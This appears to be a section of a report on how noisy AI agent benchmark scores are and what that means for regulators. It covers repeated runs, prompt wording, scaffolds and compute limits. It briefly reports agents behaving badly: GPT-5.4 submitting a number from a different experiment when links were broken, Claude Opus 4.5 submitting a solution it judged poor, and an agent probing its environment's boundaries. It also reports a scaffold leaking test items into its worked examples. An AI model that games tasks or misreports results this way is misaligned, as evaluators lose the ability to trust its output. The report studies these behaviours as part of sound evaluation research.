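Once two runs differ, the agent's loop tends to widen the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that the first difference always came within the first 1 percent of the attempt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

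In one case, the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of Django's `Paginator`, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed the file's location and searched only there. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and passed. A single pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure, since chance also affected every later step.

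This helps explain why temperature 0 does so little to make scores repeatable. It delays the first difference by a few dozen tokens, but the rest of the attempt can still unfold differently. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations and fell in none, although ten runs are too few to establish a real increase. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in both scaffolds, so a tester who chooses it for consistency may get lower scores that vary just as much.

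### Any of five attempts, or all five

Repeated runs also show whether an agent passes the same tasks each time. An agent could score 34.4 percent by always passing the same third of the tasks, or by having about a one-in-three chance on each. Two measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks.

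Suppose an agent passed a task in c of m attempts, and write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. Then for that task:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For example, if an agent passed a task 6 times in 10, it failed only 4 times, so any five of its attempts include at least one success and pass@5 is 100 percent. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, only 6 are all successes, so pass^5 is about 2.4 percent.

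DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent on at least one of five attempts, and 15.5 percent on all five. Five attempts would therefore produce both successes and failures on about 187 of the 500 tasks. If the agent had been perfectly consistent, all three figures would have been 34.4 percent. If it had instead had a 34.4 percent chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88 percent at least once in five attempts and only 0.5 percent all five times. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, solving 63.5 percent on one attempt, 76.2 percent on at least one of five, and 49.1 percent on all five.

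Which measure matters depends on how the agent is used. An attacker who can retry until something works benefits from a high pass@5, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^5. The EU AI Act lists a model's "level of autonomy" among its criteria but does not specify how many attempts the model gets. A 50 percent cut-off would include DeepSWE-preview on only one of these three measures.

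Newer models still perform inconsistently when a test is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from the benchmarks GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They scored consistency from 0, for an agent that passes a task half the time, to 1, for one that always passes or always fails it. Consistency was low across all the models, even though they spanned about two years of rapid progress.

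Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to tackle a task. Consistent failure may also be part of the explanation, since an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score.

### This test, or the ability behind it

Wang uses the law of total variance to separate run noise from task-sampling error. The total variance is the variance between tasks plus the average variance between attempts at the same task.

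DeepSWE-preview's figures in R2E-Gym are enough to separate run-to-run variation from task-sampling error. A pass-or-fail result with a 34.4 percent chance of success has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. Dividing by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points for one benchmark run, which includes both sources of error. Its square is about 4.5, and the run-to-run deviation of 1.5 points accounts for 2.25 of that. The remaining 2.26 or so comes from task sampling, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5 points.

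Averaging ten runs divides the run noise by ten but leaves the rest of the variance unchanged. The total variance falls to about 2.5 squared points, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error only to 1.5. If 400 more tasks were available, a tester could match the precision of ten runs by attempting each of about 900 tasks once, which would take 900 attempts instead of 5,000. On a subset of 50 tasks, the size that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the European Commission's research centre, an agent with the same pattern of results would have a standard error of 6.7 points for one run and 5.0 for ten.

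Whether task-sampling error matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for which questions were selected. Some pairs of models therefore show a statistically significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

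The same choice arises in law. If a rule says that a duty begins at 50 percent on a named list of tasks, only run noise can cause an error, and enough runs will show whether the duty applies. If the rule refers to autonomy, or to the ability to do software work that takes an expert several hours, the tasks are only a sample, and their selection can also cause an error. Anthropic's 2025 criterion for Claude Opus 4 required an average over 10 runs on a fixed set of hard tasks, which controls run noise well, but the company used the result as an indicator of a broader ability, so the selection of tasks also mattered.

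The usual formula for task-sampling error also understates the error, because it treats the tasks as independent random draws from everything the rule covers. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and tasks from the same project probably resemble each other. The 1.5 points are best read as the sampling error for tasks like these. They don't measure how well such tasks represent software engineering, let alone autonomy.

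Some researchers compare the two sources with the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task variance as a share of the total. A value of 1 means an agent always gets the same result on a given task, and a value near 0 means its results vary as much within a task as across the benchmark. DeepSWE-preview's figures imply a value of about 0.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation for agents that made 64 attempts at each question. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

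Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs of GPT-4o on the hardest questions are essentially unreliable. That is fair for its score of 6.6 percent on 26 questions, where their figures imply a run-to-run deviation of about 4 points. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was low because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions. It was not unusually erratic, since its variance per question was about 0.04, slightly less than GPT-5's on the easiest level. A regulator should therefore not use the intraclass correlation alone as a measure of noise.

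On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents, the more accurate model was less consistent. With web search, GPT-5 averaged 77 percent and had a correlation of 0.496, while GPT-4o averaged 64 percent and had a correlation of 0.735. GPT-5's variance per question was also higher, at about 0.09 compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues used only 50 FRAMES questions, so the pattern may not hold for the full set.

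One of the paper's formulas would mislead a regulator because it divides the variance by the total number of attempts, as if ten attempts at one task were attempts at ten different tasks. For DeepSWE-preview's ten runs, it would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.6. The paper later splits the variance correctly, keeping the part due to task sampling separate.

### How many runs does a tester need?

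How much a score changes depends first on the benchmark. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested agents on four benchmarks, using models that included two versions of GPT-5.6. The standard deviation between repeated tests of the same agent ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks. It reached 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line and has fewer than 100 tasks.

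*SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle authorisation, splits its results into small groups of scenarios. Across five models, a single run differed from the five-run mean by an average of 3.0 points, and the choice of scenarios was a larger source of uncertainty than the variation between runs. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

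Suppose a tester wants to know whether one agent is better than another on a fixed set of tasks. The tester usually accepts a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Under a bell curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The number of benchmark runs needed for each agent is then:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

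The formula includes a factor of 2 because both averages are uncertain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, it gives 8.8, which rounds up to the 9 runs mentioned earlier. The first three rows below come from Bjarnason and colleagues and show the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations in their experiments. The last row applies the same formula to the highest standard deviation that Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench.

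| Standard deviation of one benchmark run | Runs per agent to detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |
| 4.5 points | 318 | 80 | 13 |

The smallest numbers in the table apply only if the tester already knows the standard deviation. One run gives no information about it, and two or three give very little.

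Comparing methods for building agents takes even more runs. Zeng and colleagues studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompts, stored knowledge or scaffold. Each use of such a method produces a slightly different agent. In nine earlier papers, the proposed method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of the four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. None of the 171 results they surveyed included an estimate of variance, and only 6 averaged more than one run of the method.

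A score on a single long task can be noisier than a benchmark score, because it isn't averaged over many tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, researchers gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and scored how much they improved it. They ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. The typical spread of scores within one combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

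A comparison with a fixed cut-off needs about half as many runs as a comparison between two agents, because the cut-off doesn't vary. But if the question is about ability, comparing two models on the same tasks cancels out much of the task-sampling error, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises. Two models that score about 50 percent must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester treats their scores as unrelated. If the tester compares them exercise by exercise and averages many attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough. This cancellation could help testers apply the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, but not a fixed cut-off such as 50 percent, which involves no second model.

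All these calculations assume that the tester reports every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will average 2.3 points above the agent's true average on those tasks, and the worst 2.3 points below. A developer advertising a model would prefer to report the best run, but one hoping to stay below a legal cut-off would prefer the worst.

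## How much do prompts and scaffolds change a score?

Moving a model to a different scaffold changed its score by 44 percentage points in one experiment and by about 1 in another. Rewording a prompt usually changes the average score much less, although most of the evidence comes from question-answering tests without tools. Hints and extra instructions tend to matter more than rewording because they change what the agent tries to do. These effects differ between models, so a tester can't measure them on one model and use the results to correct another model's score.

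### How wording affects an agent

Rewording a prompt changes the text a model continues from, even when the meaning stays the same, so an agent may open a different file first. Two runs of the same prompt can also differ in this way. Some of the score difference between two wordings is therefore ordinary run-to-run variance, and a tester who runs each wording once can't separate that variance from the effect of the wording.

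Suppose rewording a prompt changes the pass/fail result on 100 of 500 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The gains and losses mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of about 10 tasks (the square root of 100), or 2 percentage points. If all 100 changes go the same way, the score moves by 20 points. The score therefore changes a lot only if something pushes many tasks in the same direction.

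An instruction in the prompt can lower a model's score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. One benchmark, AssistantBench, sets web research tasks and tells agents not to guess. That instruction lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it was unsure that the information was sufficient.

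The benchmark supplies some of the prompt, and the scaffold supplies the rest. AssistantBench tells an agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used told it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores.

If a task description allows two readings and the hidden tests accept only one, a small change of wording can change which reading the agent follows. Hints about tools can also affect the score, because an agent may rarely use its search tool until the prompt recommends it.

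### From formatting effects to scoring effects

Early research found that a prompt's formatting alone could change a score substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote software that generates equivalent prompt formats by changing details such as spacing, capital letters, and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

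A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models differed by at least 2 points in one format, the leading model trailed by at least 2 points in a different format about 14 percent of the time. So using the same prompt for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

These models each gave a single answer, and the main results came from checking which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that such rigid scoring had exaggerated how sensitive models are to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points.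 When they had another model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to about 0.5 points.

Testers don't always need a model to judge answers. On MATH, the ordinary scoring program already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and the results were about as stable as with a model judge.

Rewording a prompt can still change individual answers when the average stays about the same. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one answer for each of 12 templates. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73 percent of the questions overall, but for only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest science test. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies in which paraphrases change individual answers but leave overall accuracy stable. Wording therefore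 matters less to a regulator who needs an average than to one who needs to know whether a model can do a specific dangerous task.

Prompt changes have small effects on newer models' average scores. The developers' report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares three models on three tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics. The prompts differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the question. After averaging eight runs for each prompt, the developers found standard deviations between prompts of 0.3 to 1.9 points. These figures probably still include some run-to-run variation, because averaging eight runs reduces its standard deviation only to about a third. For comparison, Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 points across ten formats, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points if scores follow a bell curve.

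### What happens when the model is an agent

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on general assistance and customer service tasks, using five paraphrases of each task. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely across the 15 models, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvements. Most models were more robust to deliberately broken tools and reformatted data than to reworded instructions.

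Their measure probably overstates the effect of wording somewhat. It divides accuracy under the paraphrases by accuracy under the original wording and counts any result above 1 as 1. Even if wording had no effect, chance would put the ratio below 1 about half the time, and the cap would prevent ratios above 1 from offsetting those below it. The problem is worse on the customer service test because it had only 26 tasks.

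Other experiments changed the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. *BeyondSWE* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on four kinds of programming task. The model averaged 48.5 with the default prompt and 56.7 with a prompt that explicitly encouraged it to search for information. Most of the gain came from one kind of task, where the score rose from 41.7 to 61.1 percent. On another, it barely changed, from 61.6 to 61.7 percent. A tester could reasonably choose either prompt.

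*RealSWE* (2026) replaced the descriptions of 381 programming problems with realistic user requests. Three models' scores fell by 5.1 to 8.0 points overall, with drops of 7.6 to 11.8 points on bug fixes but only 2.5 to 5.5 on requests for new features. The realistic requests differed in information as well as wording, so the results show how much a score can depend on careful task descriptions, but don't measure sensitivity to paraphrasing.

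Rewording the prompts made little difference on one security benchmark. *PentestEval* (2025) splits an attack on a computer system into stages, each with its own prompt. The researchers wrote one careful paraphrase of every prompt and tested three models. Some individual measures changed, but the models' main weaknesses stayed the same.

Wording may matter most when the prompt gives an agent no definite task. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to choose their own activities, includes an 80-run pilot with reworded prompts. In a scenario about education, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording, and all with another. One model also went from probing the boundaries of its environment in about three turns per run to almost none. Each result comes from only ten runs, but changes this large are hard to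 attribute to chance. This is a concern for tests of loss of control, which measure what an agent tends to do as well as what it can do.

There is still little evidence on agents. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied sensitivity to instructions in single-turn tasks, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into its later actions. An experiment to settle the question would test several equivalent prompts on a full agent benchmark, run each often enough to separate the effect of wording from chance, and repeat the comparison in more than one scaffold. Until someone does this with leading models, the standard deviations of 1 or 2 points from question-answering tests are only a rough guide for agents.

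### What differs between scaffolds

METR uses two scaffolds for most of its measurements. The simpler one, ReAct, is just the basic loop of actions and results. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the proposal with the highest rating.

Some commercial coding agents have a simple structure. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Codex as a simple loop similar to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products' prompts are much longer than those of METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised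 its product for its own models.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle the growing context. Many commercial products shorten or summarise it, which saves tokens but can leave out a detail the agent needs later. Some scaffolds repeat a request when the model's server times out, and others let the attempt fail. METR had to add retries when it tested Claude Code and Codex.

### One model, two scaffolds

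Bjarnason and colleagues found the clearest contrast between scaffolds in their repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in the minimal nano-agent scaffold and 34.9 percent in the fuller R2E-Gym scaffold. With ten runs in each, the standard error of this 28.6-point difference is only about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain it.

The other two models scored higher in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview rose from 31.4 to 34.4 percent, and Qwen3-32B from 16.4 to 23.9. A tester who used nano-agent would conclude that Devstral-2 was 32 points better than DeepSWE-preview. With R2E-Gym, the gap would be half a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero with ten runs.

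Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. As a result, no single correction for the scaffold works for all three models. They averaged 6.0 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, but subtracting 6.0 from each nano-agent score would predict an R2E-Gym score 23 points too high for Devstral-2, 9 points too low for DeepSWE-preview and nearly 14 points too low for Qwen3-32B. The last two models scored higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent.

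A scaffold's effect can depend on other settings, such as temperature. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview averaged 20.4 percent in nano-agent and 19.2 percent in R2E-Gym. At the model's recommended temperature, it scored higher in R2E-Gym.

The study doesn't isolate the cause of Devstral-2's drop. R2E-Gym allowed at most 100 tool calls per attempt and nano-agent allowed 500, but attempts across the study averaged only about 31 calls, so the limit probably stopped few of them. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved about 60 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, close to the 63.8 percent it solved on a single attempt in nano-agent. This suggests that R2E-Gym made Devstral-2 less reliable on many tasks it could still solve.

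### Why the best scaffold depends on the model

One reason is that DeepSWE-preview was trained with R2E-Gym's tools and message formats. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the training helped at least as much in nano-agent, a scaffold it wasn't trained with. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, by 15.0 points in nano-agent and 10.5 in R2E-Gym.

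Another reason is that a scaffold's prompts and tools lead different models to work differently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a corrected version of CORE-Bench, whose 39 tasks ask an agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper's code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks in Codex and 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100 percent in CORE-Agent, 92.3 percent in Claude Code and 82.1 percent in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

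The scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 its worst result gave Claude Opus 4.6 its best. Each task is worth 2.6 points, and the Claude runs did not all use the same reasoning setting, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that scaffolds change scores. The gap for GPT-5.4 is much stronger evidence because its 95 percent intervals, 83 to 99 percent in Codex and 36 to 66 percent in CORE-Agent, do not overlap.

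Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs to see what the agents had done differently. GPT-5.4 read answers from an image of a chart about 1 percent of the time in Codex, compared with 56 percent in CORE-Agent. Agents that read from an image succeeded 93 percent of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only 47 percent of the time after they had abandoned that code.

Agents also repaired code differently depending on the scaffold. When the original code failed, agents in Codex usually fixed the specific fault, while agents in CORE-Agent often rewrote the program from scratch. Direct fixes succeeded 95 percent of the time and rewrites 68 percent. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrote code more often on harder tasks.

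A fault in the scaffold can also affect one model and not another. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 encountered the same kind of fault, replaced the links and completed the task.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while passing different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its pass-or-fail result differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If someone had chosen the best of three scaffolds for each task after seeing the results, both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would have scored 100 percent. Some of that improvement would come from having three attempts at each task rather than from the scaffolds' different strengths.

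### Results across many benchmarks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that the better scaffold for web browsing also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a scaffold that controls the browser through automation software. OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared specialised scaffolds with a general one of their own. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general one cost less in 20 of the 24. The specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench was CORE-Agent, the same one on which GPT-5.4 later scored so poorly. A regulator would have had good evidence for choosing CORE-Agent as the standard in 2025, but would then have badly underestimated GPT-5.4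 in 2026.

Scaffolds can also raise scores illegitimately. One scaffold for the airline tasks in τ-bench included real test items among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaderboard's data to estimate how reliably benchmarks rank models and complete systems, meaning particular models in particular scaffolds. Reliability runs from 0 for a ranking that reflects only noise to 1 for one that reflects only real differences. For complete systems it was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. For the underlying models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The EU AI Act designates models, which the benchmarks rank less reliably than complete systems.

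More tasks would help very little. If a benchmark had unlimited tasks, the reliability of its model ranking would be:

reliability = V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(match) ÷ number of scaffolds)

V(model) is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and V(match) is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Testing on more tasks reduces neither, but using more scaffolds reduces the influence of V(match). On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, a tester would need about 17 times as many scaffolds to reach 0.75.

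These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings would match between two scaffolds. The estimate was 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (95 percent interval from almost 0 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench (0.63 to 0.95). The difference between the benchmarks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A scaffold that added 10 points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged but could push several models above a fixed cut-off.

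### METR's comparison with commercial agents

Not every comparison finds a difference. METR has tested models in both Claude Code and Codex. Critics had suggested that METR underestimates models by testing them in its own scaffolds. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world performance came from Claude Code and Codex, and wrongly states that METR tests no models in them.

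In February 2026, METR published a comparison of two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, with two other scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and that of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. METR then used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results to estimate how much they could vary by chance. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, almost an even split. Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier tests with three other models had also found no major improvement from the commercial agents.

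The transcripts suggest why heavy investment in these products didn't produce higher scores. People usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user and offering to do more, although no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The blog post could therefore be right about everyday use even if the commercial agents add little to scores on an unsupervised test.

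METR checked other explanations. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. METR also found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it corrected those scores. Hua and colleagues had criticised this kind of rigid scoring in question-answering tests.

The comparison doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. METR's researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though probably not by more than a factor of two. METR had also matched its own scaffolds to the models. Preliminary measurements suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The result therefore supports choosing a scaffold for each model, as METR does, but doesn't show that any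 reasonable scaffold would work as well.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

A stronger model might need less scaffolding because it can plan, track its progress and recover from errors on its own. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified that fit this idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 52.8 percent in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 63.7 percent in its developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.0 percent in mini-SWE-agent. The survey warns that these figures come from different sources, not a controlled experiment.

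*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tests three recent models in the same three scaffolds. The table shows its results alongside the larger contrasts described above.

| Test | Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Devstral-2 | nano-agent, 63.5 | R2E-Gym, 34.9 | 28.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym, 23.9 | nano-agent, 16.4 | 7.5 |
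| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym, 34.4 | nano-agent, 31.4 | 3.0 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, 39 tasks | GPT-5.4 | Codex, 94.9 | CORE-Agent, 51.3 | 43.6 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent, 100 | OpenCode, 82.1 | 17.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Inkling | OpenCode, 91.6 | Pi, 84.1 | 7.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Kimi K3 | OpenCode, 97.7 | Pi, 96.0 | 1.7 |
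| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | GLM-5.3 | Pi, 96.6 | mini-swe-agent, 95.6 | 0.9 (before rounding) |

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, scores varied much less between scaffolds for the two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, than for Inkling. This is partly because the stronger models solved more than 95 percent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for differences. They also varied less on the 51 tasks labelled hard, where there was more room. The number of hard tasks solved ranged from 21 to 32 for Inkling (22 percentage points), from 41 to 45 for Kimi K3 (8 points), and from 43 to 44 for GLM-5.3 (2 points), although Kimi K3's difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

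The rest of the table doesn't fit any simple rule. GPT-5.4 has the largest gap, and it is a much stronger model than Qwen3-32B or DeepSWE-preview. Among the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Devstral-2 had both the highest score and the largest gap. A strong model's score can fall further in a scaffold that doesn't suit it, because a weak model fails most tasks in any scaffold.

Scaffolds probably matter less for strong models when all the scaffolds are competent general-purpose coding agents and the tasks are well within the model's ability. Tests that inform a legal decision are less likely to use only such tasks, because finding the limit of a model's ability requires tasks that it often fails. None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026, so we can only guess that scaffolds make little difference for those models until someone tests them in a second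 scaffold.

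## How much do tools, computing resources and time limits matter?

Giving one model a larger machine raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points, and a longer time limit closed most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds. Removing one tool often changes a score very little, because agents find another way to do the same work, but removing every tool that serves the same purpose can bring a score close to zero. For models that anyone can download, the choice of hosting company can matter even more. One such model scored about 80 percent on a science test through some hosts and below 40 percent through others.

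### One model, six resource settings

Each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that when the company ran the benchmark on its own machines, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because the container that held the task's environment had crashed, and most of these crashes were unrelated to the model's ability.

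The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. The software that runs containers requires two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a hosting service that tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended resources (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 percent at 1x to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent without a cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from 1x to no cap. If resources had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

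Up to about 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes. The crash rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2, which is within the range of chance, because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The agent was also completing tasks by methods that smaller machines couldn't support, such as installing large packages or running memory-hungry tests. The 3x boundary is approximate, and there may be a small benefit below it.

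One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, which works when there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The tester's choice of memory limit therefore affects which approach succeeds.

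The effect had the same direction in other Claude models but varied in size. It was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If those attempts varied as much as DeepSWE-preview's did in R2E-Gym, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from Terminal-Bench. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need less memory than Terminal-Bench tasks.

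Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher cap, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a cap of three times the guaranteed amount. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match.

### When the clock runs out

Most agent tests also have a wall-clock limit, so a slow server can make a model fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Anthropic's staff noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic delayed the model's replies, though they hadn't measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which an outside evaluator can't easily do.

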